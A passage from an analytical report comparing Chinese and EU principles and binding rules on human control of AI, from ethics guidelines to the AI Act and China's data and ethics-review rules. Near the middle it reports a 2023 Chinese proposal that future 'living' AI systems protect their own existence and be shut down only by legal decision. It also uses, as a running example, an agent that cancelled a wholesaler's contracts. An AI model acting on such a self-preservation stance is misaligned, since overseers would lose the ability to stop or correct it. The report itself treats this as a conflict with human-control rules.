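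Three of the five roughly match the leading principles in the survey by Jobin and colleagues. That survey's top two, transparency and fairness, are missing, and promoting innovation is included, though no Western mapping study ranks it that high. Human control is not on the list. It could fall under putting people first or safety, but the review doesn't say so. It does mention 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") as one of the Governance Principles.

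The review is not a mapping study, since it has no list of the 40 guidelines and no coding scheme. It is also unclear which documents the consensus covers, because the sentence about "all the guidelines" directly follows a description of five Chinese ones and may refer only to those. Besides describing the guidelines, the authors recommend public education to help a consensus form and hope that China will gain more influence over international standards. They concede that the existing agreement needs further theoretical work.

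### Shared norms or shared words

Some researchers conclude from such comparisons that the world is settling on a common set of norms. *From What to How* (2019) compares the Beijing principles with the OECD principles, the EU guidelines and two earlier European lists, and finds that they "bear remarkable similarity to the common framework". Zhu also finds that all three Chinese texts of 2019 include the five leading principles identified by Jobin and colleagues and add two more, one on inclusiveness and one on openness and sharing.

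The documents are similar, but they were not written independently. One of the two earlier lists in *From What to How* is AI4People, which drew on the Asilomar principles and supplied the EU group's ethical principles. If drafters copy from one another, five similar lists may represent closer to two separate opinions. The larger samples have the same problem. The AI Now Institute, an American research centre, produced three of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines, and the IEEE produced two.

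Jobin and colleagues, often cited for the convergence they found, were just as concerned with its limits. They report that the documents differ over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice. Responsibility is the best example for human control, because the 60 documents counted under that heading include opposite positions. Some hold that only humans can ultimately be responsible for what a machine does, while one suggests holding AI accountable in a human-like manner.

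Other studies have found the same thing with other words. Perov and Golovkov (2024), in *Ethics Documents in the Field of AI. Concepts, Achievements and Problems*, describe the documents as largely repetitive but find that Russian texts call for transparency in how people develop and use AI, whereas foreign texts mostly call for transparent systems. They compare only three documents closely, so this only suggests a difference. Corrêa and colleagues take an example about privacy from Fjeld and colleagues. In their account, the Chinese white paper of 2018 accepts that AI may gather more information than people have consented to, while an Indian discussion paper calls for the population to know enough to give real consent. A 2024 version of their study includes among the lessons of the earlier work that convergence does not mean unanimity. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI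 Ethics*, add that the documents vary enormously in content, so it is doubtful whether they should all count equally.

In Hagendorff's table, the Asilomar principles, the Beijing principles, the OECD principles and the EU guidelines (cited with the date 2018, so apparently in their draft version) all have marks for both oversight and autonomy. Yet their demands range from a choice made before delegation, in the Asilomar principles, to the supervision of a running system, in the EU guidelines. The marks are defensible because each text says something about control, but they don't show whether an operator could stop a system.

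Coders can also overlook content in the documents. Hagendorff writes that none of the 21 guidelines discusses the danger of a malevolent general AI or existential threats, although the Beijing principles mention superintelligence and Asilomar's principle 22 covers self-improving systems. Corrêa and colleagues name the OECD Recommendation as part of the 2019 survey, but that survey stopped collecting documents a month before the OECD adopted the Recommendation. Such mistakes are hard to avoid with dozens of documents, but they are a reason to give little weight to differences of a few percentage points.

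Even the names of the categories can mislead. Zhu coded 262 Chinese academic articles on AI ethics, nearly all from 2019 and 2020, and found that threats to human agency were the third most discussed issue, with 88 articles, after privacy (99) and equality (95). The 88 articles are about whether someone can marry an AI, whether a general AI would be a moral agent, and what happens if machines surpass people. Zhu put worries about users who depend too much on AI in a separate group of 42 articles. A reader of the EU guidelines might mistake the "human agency" count for evidence of a shared concern for users' informed choices.

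Searching for a word can also lead to the opposite error, missing an idea that is expressed in other words. When UNESCO was drafting its recommendation on AI ethics, Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" between humans and AI as a core value. According to Zhu, several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but others would not accept the word "harmony" or the Chinese slogan about a shared future for mankind. The final text, which 193 states adopted in 2021, instead uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". It also says that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment, which is much of what Zeng had wanted.

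## Explanations for the differences between China and Europe

The EU expert group wanted oversight to vary with the risk and wanted people to be able to contest decisions. China's Ethical Norms call for AI that people can stop using at any time and that "always" remains under human control. Scholars have offered political and philosophical reasons for such differences. Two simpler reasons are that different kinds of institutions wrote the texts and that Chinese drafters chose some of their words for foreign readers.

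*AI Governance and Ethics*, by Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, profiled Australia, China, the EU, India and the United States, and found the most developed initiatives in China and the EU. Most comparisons of China and the EU cover AI ethics or strategy as a whole, with little on human control, so their explanations are worth checking against the provisions themselves.

### Politics and the protection of individuals

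The political explanation is that European oversight protects individuals, including from their own governments, while Chinese control keeps AI within a social order that the party-state defines. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compares the aims of the two AI strategies, how each promotes AI and whom the policies are meant to benefit. It characterises the EU's strategy by its protection of fundamental rights, and China's by innovation and, more recently, "common prosperity".

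Much the same team had already studied China alone in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), analysing policy documents and the debates around them, with a close look at privacy and medicine. They found that Chinese privacy rules restrain companies but make large exceptions for security, health and "significant public interests". European data protection law also has a vague public-interest exception. They considered the crucial difference to be that EU judges can review whether legislation is permissible, whereas Chinese courts are subordinate to the legislature and in practice to the Communist Party. This also affects human control, because a right to refuse AI gives little protection against a government that decides for itself when the right applies.

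One of Roberts and colleagues' medical examples is WeDoctor, a company backed by Tencent. It was among 130 companies that agreed with local governments to give people in the countryside free check-ups. The results went to WeDoctor's cloud without individual consent, linked to each person's identification number. The company used them to train its AI products, including one that suggests diagnoses to village doctors. Roberts and colleagues see this as placing the benefit of the group above individual autonomy, though they also note that China has only about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.4.

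Article 3(3) of the later Ethical Norms, by contrast, calls for full respect for people's right to know about and consent to the use of their personal information. A preference for the group may explain what happened to the villagers' data, but not this provision.

MERICS compared the 2019 Chinese principles with the use of AI in healthcare, self-driving cars and public security, and found a large gap between principle and practice. Companies that had pledged to develop AI ethically were selling facial recognition to the security services, and several video surveillance projects required software that could identify Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. MERICS argues that China's leaders see no contradiction because they rank national security and stability above individual rights.

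The surveillance projects are the best evidence for the political explanation. Officers could supervise such a system closely and switch it off at any time, so it could remain "always under human control" as Article 3(4) requires, although the Norms' articles on discrimination would count against it. Recent rules on ethics reviews also protect both people and the political order. Under the draft rules, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, review committees must confirm that AI endangers neither human lives nor "the Communist Party-led social order". China released a final trial version in April 2026.

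The strongest counterexample is the right to refuse or leave an AI service, which a person can use without showing any benefit to society. Beijing's wish to rein in companies at the time could explain this right, but it would not explain why Article 7 also limits the power of officials who manage AI. Article 7 may never be enforced against any official, but the committee still chose to write it.

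### Whether trust in the state explains the wording

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare China's eight Governance Principles of 2019 with the EU group's seven requirements, and use opinion surveys and popular culture to explain the differences. They argue that the Chinese principles can guide developers instead of forbidding things because Chinese citizens trust the state to protect them from companies. Europeans, in their view, also want protection from the state because they remember totalitarianism.

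In a 2018 Ipsos survey, around 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI. But MERICS cites a 2019 survey in which over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. The two results are compatible, since people can trust AI and still object to some of its uses. When Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said in 2018 that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience, social media users attacked him for it.

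Public discontent may have helped produce the individual rights in the Norms. According to the official notice from the expert committee, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, the drafters fully considered society's concerns about privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness.

Fung and Etienne also warn against assuming that democracies avoid surveillance. They cite a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. These figures are shares of countries and do not measure how many people each government watches or for what purpose.

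### Harmony between humans and machines

The Governance Principles call for AI to promote "human-machine harmony" (人机和谐), and the Ethical Norms repeat the phrase and add "friendliness" (友好). The philosophical explanation is that Confucian and related ideas lead Chinese writers to seek a good relationship with machines, while Western writers seek mastery over them.

Zeng Yi, who contributed to both texts, made this case in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (2020), a set of slides for the German Ethics Council. The slides trace harmony with AI to the Confucian ideal of harmony in the family, in government and between countries. They distinguish views of AI as a tool, as a partner and as a competitor or enemy, and attribute the last view to "Most Countries in Western Society". This account does not fit the principle sets very well. The EU guidelines treat AI as something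 to supervise and test, as people do with a powerful tool, and the Shanghai guidelines of 2019 explicitly call AI products tools.

Fung and Etienne find that the Chinese principles reflect a Confucian preference for promoting good conduct, and the European ones an Enlightenment preference for prohibiting harm. One of their main examples is that AI "must be fair" in the EU text, whereas the Chinese text would eliminate prejudice only "as much as possible". That qualifier is in the English version, but the Chinese original by the same committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) calls for eliminating prejudice and discrimination (消除偏见和歧视) without it. Their other example, that China wants to "continuously improve" transparency, matches the Chinese. They offer little on human control apart from the ability of Europeans to contest an AI system's decisions.

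The philosophical explanation has difficulty with Article 3 of the Norms, which calls for harmony in one paragraph and permanent human control in another. Harmony could include control, and some Chinese philosophers think it should. According to Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, many of them want people to guide AI and sometimes suppress it, out of respect for natural ways of life. Many also doubt that machines will become more intelligent than people, which may be one reason there is relatively little panic about AI in the East. But if harmony can justify both partnering with machines and suppressing them, it does not explain why a drafter chose one over the other.

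Zeng's work on future AI takes the idea of partnership much further. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng drafted with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun, concern systems that match or surpass human intelligence and that the drafters would regard as alive. Under the principles, such systems should help to draw up the laws of a shared society, and people should respect the systems' privacy unless this actually threatens human safety. The systems should also protect their own existence without endangering others, unless they break the law and a legal decision ends their lives.

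These principles conflict with the Norms. Article 3(4) lets people suspend an AI system at any time without giving a reason, whereas ending the existence of one of Zeng's living systems would ordinarily require legal grounds. The drafters avoid the conflict for now by classifying today's AI as lifeless and therefore still there to serve. But the Norms put no time limit on human control, and the word 始终 ("always") leaves no obvious room for a later partnership of equals.

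In the slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng presents living in harmony with advanced AI as the long-term aim, but draws a red line against abandoning "Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control" in the meantime. Zeng also asks whether human control could itself bring catastrophe, and argues that the future needs "beneficial human" beings as well as beneficial AI. On this view, human control may not be a sufficient safeguard, since the people in control can also be dangerous.

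*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026), a more recent report from Shanghai, tries to build both ideas into a procedure. It calls for ethics to move beyond the "binary opposition between humans and machines" and proposes contracts between people and superintelligent AI. A monitoring mechanism would look for ethical friction in real time. When it found a conflict, it would suspend the matter, using a logic with four truth values instead of the usual two, and pass it to people for deliberation, so that humanity kept its "ultimate decision-making authority". This resembles oversight by exception, which a European regulator would find familiar. The report draws on Hobbes, Goethe and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk as well as Chinese thinkers, so its origins are not purely Confucian.

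Countries that share a Confucian tradition can evidently have very different politics. Japan and South Korea share much of that tradition, yet both adhere to the OECD principles, which present human oversight as a safeguard for human rights and democratic values. Fung and Etienne themselves note that the Japanese have relatively little trust in their government and have produced influential dystopian science fiction.

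Some readings of harmony are more suspicious. MERICS suggests that the phrase, read with the 2017 plan's call for "public opinion guidance", may show an intention to prepare society for more monitoring. This is possible, but the sentence in the Governance Principles is about human values and the progress of civilisation, and does not mention monitoring. Big Think argues more modestly that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

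### Scientists, companies and ministries

Texts by similar authors resemble one another across borders to some extent, as they should if the kind of institution matters. Scientists had a large part in both the Asilomar and the Beijing principles, and both deal with races between developers and with AI far more capable than today's. The industry alliance's Joint Pledge, by contrast, calls for prompt human takeover, a practical matter for anyone who has to keep a system running. The science ministry's committee wrote about qualities that systems should acquire and about the capacity to assess them, as one might expect from people who advise regulators.

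This explanation is less convincing given who wrote the texts. According to MERICS, the science ministry and the city government backed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which led work on the Beijing principles. Zeng worked on those principles, both of the committee's texts and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) describes Chinese AI ethics as the work of a fairly stable group from government, universities and companies, with government actors in the lead. If the same group writes most of the texts, knowing which body issued a text tells us less about its origin.

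An even stronger counterexample is that the same committee produced both the 2019 Governance Principles, which do not specify who should exercise control, and the 2021 Ethical Norms, which give people rights to refuse, leave and suspend. The committee's task had changed, since the preamble to the Norms states that they refine and implement the earlier principles. A text with that purpose will usually contain more specific demands, whoever writes it. Political pressure on technology companies had also grown by 2021.

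Institutions explain even less of the difference between China and Europe, because the European Commission also appointed a mixed panel. One possible difference is that the European panel included civil society, whereas MERICS describes the Chinese committee as experts from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and private AI companies. This may explain why the European text is stronger on what happens to a person after a bad decision, since campaigners for consumers or civil liberties are likely to care about that. But this is a guess without records of who proposed which sentence.

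### Words for foreign readers

China has a clear motive to write with foreign readers in mind. Roberts and colleagues (2020) say the 2017 plan includes leadership in defining ethical norms and standards among its aims. MERICS connects Chinese scholars' international work with the government's wish for more "discourse power" (话语权), or influence over how other countries discuss a subject.

The diplomatic explanation is the easiest to test, because one can compare what Chinese and foreign readers saw. China Daily published an English version of the Governance Principles on the day they appeared. It differs from the Chinese in several places:

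| Chinese text, translated literally | English version in China Daily |
|---|---|
| Respect the rights and interests of humankind (人类权益) | "respecting human rights" |
| Economic, social and ecological sustainable development | "the UN sustainable development goals" |
| Open and orderly (有序) competition | "open and fair competition" |
| Eliminate prejudice and discrimination | Eliminate them "as much as possible" |
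| Guard against (防范) the use of AI for illegal activities | Such use "should be strictly prohibited" |

The first three changes support the diplomatic explanation. The English is closer than the Chinese to the language of the United Nations and liberal democracies, and it omits the reference to order. The change to "human rights" has also affected scholarship. MERICS cautions that "human rights" in the Governance Principles does not imply liberal democratic values, but the Chinese text does not use the ordinary term for human rights, 人权.

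The fourth change does not fit the idea that the translation was meant to impress European readers, because it weakens a promise to eliminate discrimination. A translator may have thought the promise unrealistic. The English version also barely changes the principle on control, which is about the properties of AI systems in both languages. One translation of the Norms later added "meaningful" to "human control", which is better evidence for the idea, although it may reflect one research centre's preference.

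All this concerns translations. Explaining the Chinese texts themselves would require evidence that the drafters adopted ideas for foreign readers that they would not have adopted for Chinese ones. The 2021 Norms use 人权 (human rights) in Article 3(1), but China's constitution has contained the term since 2004. The sentence on keeping AI always under human control reappears in China's own AI safety framework, whose main readers are Chinese companies and officials.

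Harmony is the hardest case for the diplomatic explanation. A drafter who only wanted approval from abroad would have kept to familiar terms, but Zeng proposed harmony to UNESCO as a core value. Diplomacy can also aim to persuade, and getting other governments to adopt a Chinese term would be a greater success than repeating theirs. But if the diplomatic explanation covers both borrowed and distinctively Chinese wording, it is as hard to refute as the appeal to harmony.

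The shared vocabulary may also simply reflect common sources and training. MERICS takes the similarity between the Governance Principles and the EU guidelines as a sign that Chinese researchers were already looking to European ideas. Fung and Etienne point out that AI researchers in China, Europe and the United States study much the same curriculum and publish in the same venues. In their sample of authors from one major AI conference, nearly 30% had earned their first degree in China. Engineers with this training would write "robustness" and "traceability" in a set of principles even without a diplomatic audience.

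Claims that countries agree on AI ethics can be diplomatic. In December 2024, Zeng told Science and Technology Daily, in *Tech with Heart, AI for Good*, that 95% of the topics in AI ethics guidelines were consistent across countries. Four years earlier, Zeng had reported in slides for the German Ethics Council that none of at least 76 sets of principles covered more than 70% of the finer topics. Both statements may be true, since countries can share broad topics and still differ over details. In *The AI Global Order*, Burnay and Circiumaru expect AI governance to fragment severely, even though governments agree that AI should be "human-centered".

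## How the provisions entered binding rules

Since 2021 both the EU and China have turned parts of these principles into law. The EU put human oversight into one article of its AI Act, but that article will not apply before December 2027. China's binding provisions are spread across a data protection law, rules on recommendation algorithms and a procedure for ethics reviews. Its broadest statements about human control remain advisory.

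### From the guidelines to Article 14

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, lists the seven requirements from the expert group's 2019 guidelines as non-binding principles. Under "human agency and oversight", AI should be a tool that serves people and respects their dignity and autonomy, and humans should be able to control and oversee it appropriately. Article 14, titled "Human oversight", addresses only the part about control.

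The guidelines were meant for every AI system, but Article 14 covers only "high-risk" ones. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include checking a person's creditworthiness, ranking job applicants and deciding on welfare benefits. The European Commission also mentions police systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body has to assess under existing safety law.

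The system that refused the baker's loan is therefore high-risk if she applied in her own name, but probably not if she applied as a company, because the category covers only natural persons. The agent that cancelled the wholesaler's contracts is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14's oversight requirements do not apply to it, although the purchasing manager needed a stop button more urgently than most.

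In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made the product group smaller. It narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient, and it moves machinery to a list of products that mostly follow the law of their own sector. Lawmakers are to add requirements like those of Article 14 to these sectoral laws "in due course". Cars were already on that list, so an emergency brake like SMIRK falls under vehicle law.

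### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

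- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

So the software firm that supplies the baker's bank would have to sell a system that lets a person reverse its refusals. A "safe" halt might leave applications pending instead of counting them as refused. But the bank doesn't have to choose the loan officer who knows the bakery as its overseer, and no overseer has to reverse a refusal. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" also applies to all five abilities, and it is about as loose as the OECD's "appropriate to the context".

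Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of the five to provide by design. A provider can show a warning on the screen, but in the 2025 trial even trained doctors did worse when given faulty advice.

Article 14 handles the relation between oversight and testing better than the guidelines, which traded one off against the other. Under the Act, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality and accuracy. A high-risk system used by a bank therefore needs both good testing and a human overseer.

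Under another recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a system should, where appropriate, respond to its human operator and have built-in limits that it cannot override. It should also help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, so an authority could act against a provider who ignored this one only if the provider had also breached Article 14.

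### What deployers owe

The 2020 assessment list let an organisation select a type of oversight, such as human-in-the-loop, without naming an overseer. Article 26 of the EU AI Act closes this gap for high-risk systems by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

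If the bank gave one employee four hundred refusals a day to review, that employee could cite the phrase "necessary support" and argue that the bank had not provided enough time. The bank would reply that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and the article sets no maximum caseload. Article 26 also makes monitoring easier for banks, which fulfil that duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

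The 2026 amendment relaxed a duty on every provider and deployer of AI, whatever the risk. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures that support its development. The EU made this change because the old duty was costly for small companies.

The bank must tell the baker that it uses a high-risk AI system to make or assist decisions about people. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, she can also obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the refusal significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She cannot use Article 86 to have a person make the decision again.

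### The two-person rule

The Act's strictest form of oversight applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, typically by their faces. If a football stadium may lawfully scan spectators for banned fans, for example, it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the identification.

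In Baum and Laux's terms, these two people are a gate rather than a switch. The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree, and the stadium would then have two signatures based on one person's judgement.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a mistaken match can do far more harm to a suspect or an asylum seeker than to a football fan who loses an evening. Article 26 keeps a weaker safeguard for police searches of recorded material with such a system. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but a single officer's confirmation could be enough to satisfy that requirement.

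### The postponed dates

Under the original AI Act, Article 14 was to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline, and set these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit checks and recruitment;
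- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Union's two reasons are that the technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national arrangements for assessing and supervising high-risk systems. The point about standards is fair for Article 14 in particular, because a provider can hardly prove that people can "effectively" oversee a system before anyone has specified how to measure effective oversight.

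If the bank's system is on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, so an unchanged system could stay outside them indefinitely. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare office that bought its system in 2025 could run it for five years before the provider and the office have to meet the requirements. Until the new dates, authorities cannot enforce Article 14, and nobody can know how strictly they will interpret it.

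### A Chinese right to refuse automated decisions

China's most important binding provision on human oversight is in the Personal Information Protection Law, which the national legislature passed on 20 August 2021, five weeks before the expert committee published the Ethical Norms. The law took effect on 1 November. When the committee wrote the rights to refuse and leave AI services into the Norms, the legislature had therefore already passed a similar right.

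Article 24 of the law covers automated decisions that use personal information. Whoever makes them must ensure that the process is transparent and the result fair, and may not set unreasonably different prices or other terms for different people. A company that uses automated decisions to send people information or advertising must offer a version that does not depend on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. If an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and reject a decision made solely by automated means.

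This goes beyond the Norms, which gave the baker neither reasons nor a second decision. If she lived in Hangzhou, she could ask her bank why it had refused her and reject a purely automated refusal. The law does not specify what the bank must do next, though presumably a person has to take part in any new decision. The right resembles Article 22 of the EU's GDPR and has the same loophole, since it covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Unlike Article 22, it has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

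Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. They cover, among others, services that select or rank content, filter search results or make dispatching decisions. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), providers must build into the product an option to turn off personalised recommendations and explain the basic logic of its recommendations to users. They must also offer a mode for minors that limits content and usage time.

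The off switch is close to what Article 16 of the Norms calls leaving the "AI mode", and is now mandatory for one kind of service. Turning personalisation off stops the service from using a profile of the user, which is probably what most people want from the switch, but an algorithm may still select what the user sees. A video app, for example, still has to put some video first, and may choose the one that most other people watched.

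Han Kun's survey ends with 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, such as artificial companions. In the December 2025 draft, China's internet regulator proposed that users be able to leave such a service by pressing a button or typing a keyword. The draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation if a user said they intended to kill themselves. This requirement is one of the few places in Chinese rule-making where the Joint Pledge's idea of takeover reappears in a concrete form.

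### Ethics reviews of AI projects

Article 24 and the algorithm rules protect people dealing with AI systems already in use. In early April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures that apply from the research and development stage. They cover AI projects that may pose ethical risks, for instance to human dignity, public order, or life and health.

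Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full translation of the rules. Universities, companies, hospitals and other organisations that do work covered by the rules must set up an ethics committee, and those without an adequate one must use an outside service centre. The head of a project submits a plan, a description of the algorithms and data, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members attend the review meeting under the general procedure, and the committee normally has 30 days to decide. It can approve the project, send it back for revision or refuse it.

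"Controllability and trustworthiness" (可控可信), the title of Article 3(4) of the Norms, is one of six subjects the committee must examine. Under this heading reviewers check:

- whether the system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference;
- whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation;
- whether the developers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.

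The check on users specifies who should have control, which the Governance Principles of 2019 did not. For a city's traffic lights, reviewers would look for something like a manual mode that the traffic bureau's staff can operate. But control of "basic operation" may not include the power to reverse a single decision. The committee also reviews a development project, so it cannot ensure that the bureau later staffs the control room.

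The August 2025 draft, which CSET translated, was somewhat stricter about emergencies, requiring that people be able to take timely remedial measures. The final version refers instead to whether a response plan exists. A committee can check a plan more easily, since many projects have no working system yet, but a plan is also easier to produce than a remedy that works. The draft's risk assessment covered intended use, misuse and abuse, while the final version mentions only the expected application. The OECD, by contrast, added misuse to its principles in 2024.

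For some projects, approval by the committee isn't enough, and government bodies organise a second review by experts. The industry ministry's own explanation of the measures (2026), published in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, lists three kinds:

1. systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health;
2. models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
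3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

This list differs from the EU's. A driverless bus would probably need expert review in China, but the bank's lending system would not, because refusing a loan does not endanger anyone's health. The category on public opinion concerns the authorities' control over society more than a user's control over a machine, which fits the political explanation of Chinese AI policy. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out that the Chinese list only triggers a further review. In the EU, classification as high-risk brings continuing obligations.

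Projects can skip the expert review if another procedure, such as registering an algorithm with the authorities, already makes compliance with ethical requirements a condition. The ministry presents this as relief for companies. The exemption could cover many systems in the category on public opinion, because recommendation services that can influence public opinion already have to register.

After approving a project, the committee reviews it again at least once a year in most cases, or every six months if it needed expert review, and can suspend or terminate the work. The committee usually belongs to the organisation running the project, although the measures require that it be able to work independently. A project leader can appeal against the committee's decision within three working days. People whom the system might affect have no such appeal, but they can presumably report violations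 through the channels that the measures require.

Geopolitechs adds that audits of ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms now require a way for humans to override the algorithms, to protect workers from exploitation. The ethics measures contain no such requirement. They mention "algorithmic exploitation" only to say that reviewers should check whether developers have taken steps to prevent it.

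### Advice on keeping control

The standards committee TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The second version, published a year later, repeats the Norms' strongest sentence, on keeping AI always under human control. Neither the Norms nor either version of the framework is binding.

The same committee published its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications (TC260-005) on 19 May 2026. One of their nine principles is "Control Remains with Humans" (SESEC, *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2026), and their "minimum requirements" include maintaining human control. Like the committee's guideline of January 2021, the guidelines are only advisory, so companies are free to ignore even the minimum requirements.

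Under the official interpretation, developers should ensure transparency and control, service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up mechanisms for emergency intervention, and users should use AI rationally and protect themselves. For the traffic bureau, an emergency mechanism might be a manual mode and a telephone line staffed at night. The interpretation does not specify who may trigger an intervention or how quickly it must take effect.

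### What binds and what a firm risks

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law; human oversight duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding, applies since 2018 | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Binding, applies since November 2021 | In serious cases, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
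| Algorithm recommendation rules | Binding, apply since March 2022 | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty |
| Ethics review measures | Binding on a trial basis since April 2026 | Only through other laws |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 1.0 and 2.0 | Advisory | None |
| TC260-005 guidelines | Advisory | None |

The AI Act figures, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, are maximum fines, and the higher of the two applies to large companies. The fines apply to providers who fail to build in oversight and deployers who fail to assign it. They are harder to apply when an overseer approves everything without looking. An authority could argue that the system does not allow "effective" oversight or that the overseer lacked training, but it could not fine the bank just because its overseer missed an error.

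The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise and enforce the rules for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those in the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. The Office can also charge a company that disobeys its orders up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The ethics review measures are the hardest of the binding texts to enforce because they refer violations to laws with other purposes, namely those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The law on scientific progress would probably fit best if a developer of traffic lights skipped the review, but it is unclear which of these laws anyone would have broken if the committee did the review and overlooked the lack of a manual mode.

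Their application is also at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme to explore how to carry out the reviews in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

The two data protection laws have a longer record. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a bank to avoid the article by having an employee approve a decision that the score has already determined. In China, the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in July 2022 for breaking three laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law. The case shows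 that violating the law can bring serious penalties, but it mainly concerned the collection of passengers' data and is little guide to how the regulator would treat a bank that refused to explain a decision.

### Who can demand a person and who can stop a system

In both the EU and China, a person who wants a human to review a decision has to rely on data protection law. In the EU, a baker turned down by a bank can ask for human intervention under the GDPR if the refusal was fully automated and the contract or consent exception applies. In China, she can refuse a fully automated decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the powers to override and reverse decisions to the overseer, so the baker would have to persuade the bank to use them.

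The binding rules allow more people to stop a system. Under the AI Act, the overseer must have the means to halt it, the deployer must suspend it when it presents a risk, and authorities can have it withdrawn from the market. In China, an ethics committee can suspend a development project, and the authorities can suspend an app that handles personal information unlawfully. Users of a recommendation service can turn off personalisation.

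None of these rules gives ordinary users the right to suspend a whole system "at any time", as Article 3(4) of the Norms does if read literally. Even the wholesaler's purchasing manager, whose agent works for her alone, gets little help from them. Her agent is not high-risk under the EU rules. In China, a committee may have checked whether users can intervene in the agent's operation, but only if its development posed ethical risks. Otherwise, she depends on her contract with the software firm.

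### Which phrases survived

The EU AI Act uses "oversight" in the title of Article 14, but mentions "human agency" only in the preamble's account of the guidelines. Article 14 does not name the three loop models, though it keeps parts of them. The power to reverse an output is what a human in the loop needs, and the decision not to use the system in a particular case is a small part of being in command. The article omits the human in command's wider task of watching a system's economic and social effects. The stop button changed status the most, from a question in a voluntary checklist to a legal requirement that can also be met by "a similar procedure". The right to opt out of AI decisions, which the expert group had dropped from its draft, was not restored.

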